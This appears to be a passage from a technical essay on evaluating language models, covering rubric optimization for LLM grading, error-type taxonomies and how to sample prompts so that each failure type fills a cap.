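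Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, improve the instructions that a model follows when it grades students' answers. Their method, CARO, defines an error type by the correct score and the score the model gave, such as giving a 1 to an answer that deserved a 0. Each candidate instruction targets one error type. CARO selects candidates by

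performance + λ · (1 if no selected candidate targets that type, otherwise 0)

with performance rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and λ set to 0.3. Suppose CARO has selected a candidate for the 0-to-1 error. A second candidate for that error, with a performance of 0.90, then loses to a candidate for a new error with 0.65, because the bonus raises the latter to 0.95. This λ is easier to interpret than a weight on cosine similarity, since it lets a new type win with a performance up to 0.3 lower.

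CARO graded 78 percent of answers correctly, compared with 70 percent for an earlier method. Chu and colleagues don't report testing different values of λ, but the bonus for new types of error probably wasn't the main source of the gain. The gain fell from 15 points on the dataset with two possible scores to 7 points with three and 2 points with five, even though two scores allow only two types of error and five allow twenty.

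### How far to trust the types

A prompt's subject often does not show why a model failed, which is a reason to look at the responses. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to identify the first major error in each of about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets. On three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning, about 44 percent of the errors were not mainly about reasoning, such as miscalculations, counting mistakes and missing parts of an answer. Varying the reasoning problems in such a benchmark could leave many of these errors unchanged.

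However, a judge model or an embedding can sort errors badly. When Huang and colleagues varied the settings of their grouping algorithm, two failures that shared a group under at least one setting did so under 55 to 82 percent of settings on average, depending on the model. So some pairs would count toward the same cap under one setting and toward different caps under another. People still found the groups coherent. They picked out the odd one 93 percent of the time when shown four failures from one group and one from another, compared with 20 percent by chance, though a difference in subject could have helped them.

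Ashury-Tahan and colleagues merged the judge's labels into a list of 17 error types. A second model picked the assigned type over a randomly chosen one in 92 percent of cases. This is an easy test, because guessing would score 50 percent and the random type is often plainly wrong. The list covered 95 percent of the errors, but they built it from those same errors, so the figure does not measure how well the list would cover a new model's mistakes.

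A fixed list of failure types lets evaluators compare models over time, while a list written for each model can include new types. An evaluator can keep the fixed list, add a category for errors that don't fit it, and have someone read those errors regularly. Without that category, a judge may assign a new kind of failure to a familiar type that has already reached its cap.

Types of failure carry over to new models to some extent. Saban predicted which groups of tasks a new model would mostly fail from the most similar earlier model. Given one group the new model mostly failed and one it did not, this method ranked the two correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a majority vote of the earlier models. But the new models were about as capable as the old ones, and Saban makes no claim about much stronger models.

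### When to use prompt similarity

Before any model has responded, an evaluator can compare only the prompts. Prompt similarity is also better for removing near-duplicates from a pool of a million prompts, since embedding the prompts usually costs far less than collecting and judging a million answers. It also suits a benchmark meant for future models, because a set built from one model's failures may miss later models' weaknesses.

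Finding rare types of failure by observation can take many queries. If a type occurs on one prompt in 1,000, random testing needs about 3,000 prompts on average to fill a cap of 3. The number of queries matters most when people judge the answers.

The two approaches can be used in sequence. Suppose an evaluator can run 100 prompts and chooses the first 50 for variety, including some at random. Those 50 produce 16 failures, of which 11 involve dates, 4 negation and 1 unit conversion. With a cap of 3 failures per type, only unit conversion needs more examples. If half the prompts similar to that failure also fail, it will take about four more to find the other two, which leaves about 46 for prompts unlike any tried so far.

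An ordinary similarity penalty would steer the search away from the single unit-conversion failure as strongly as from the 11 date failures. The evaluator could instead penalize similarity only to failures whose type has reached its cap, and reward similarity to the others. This rule would still need a λ.
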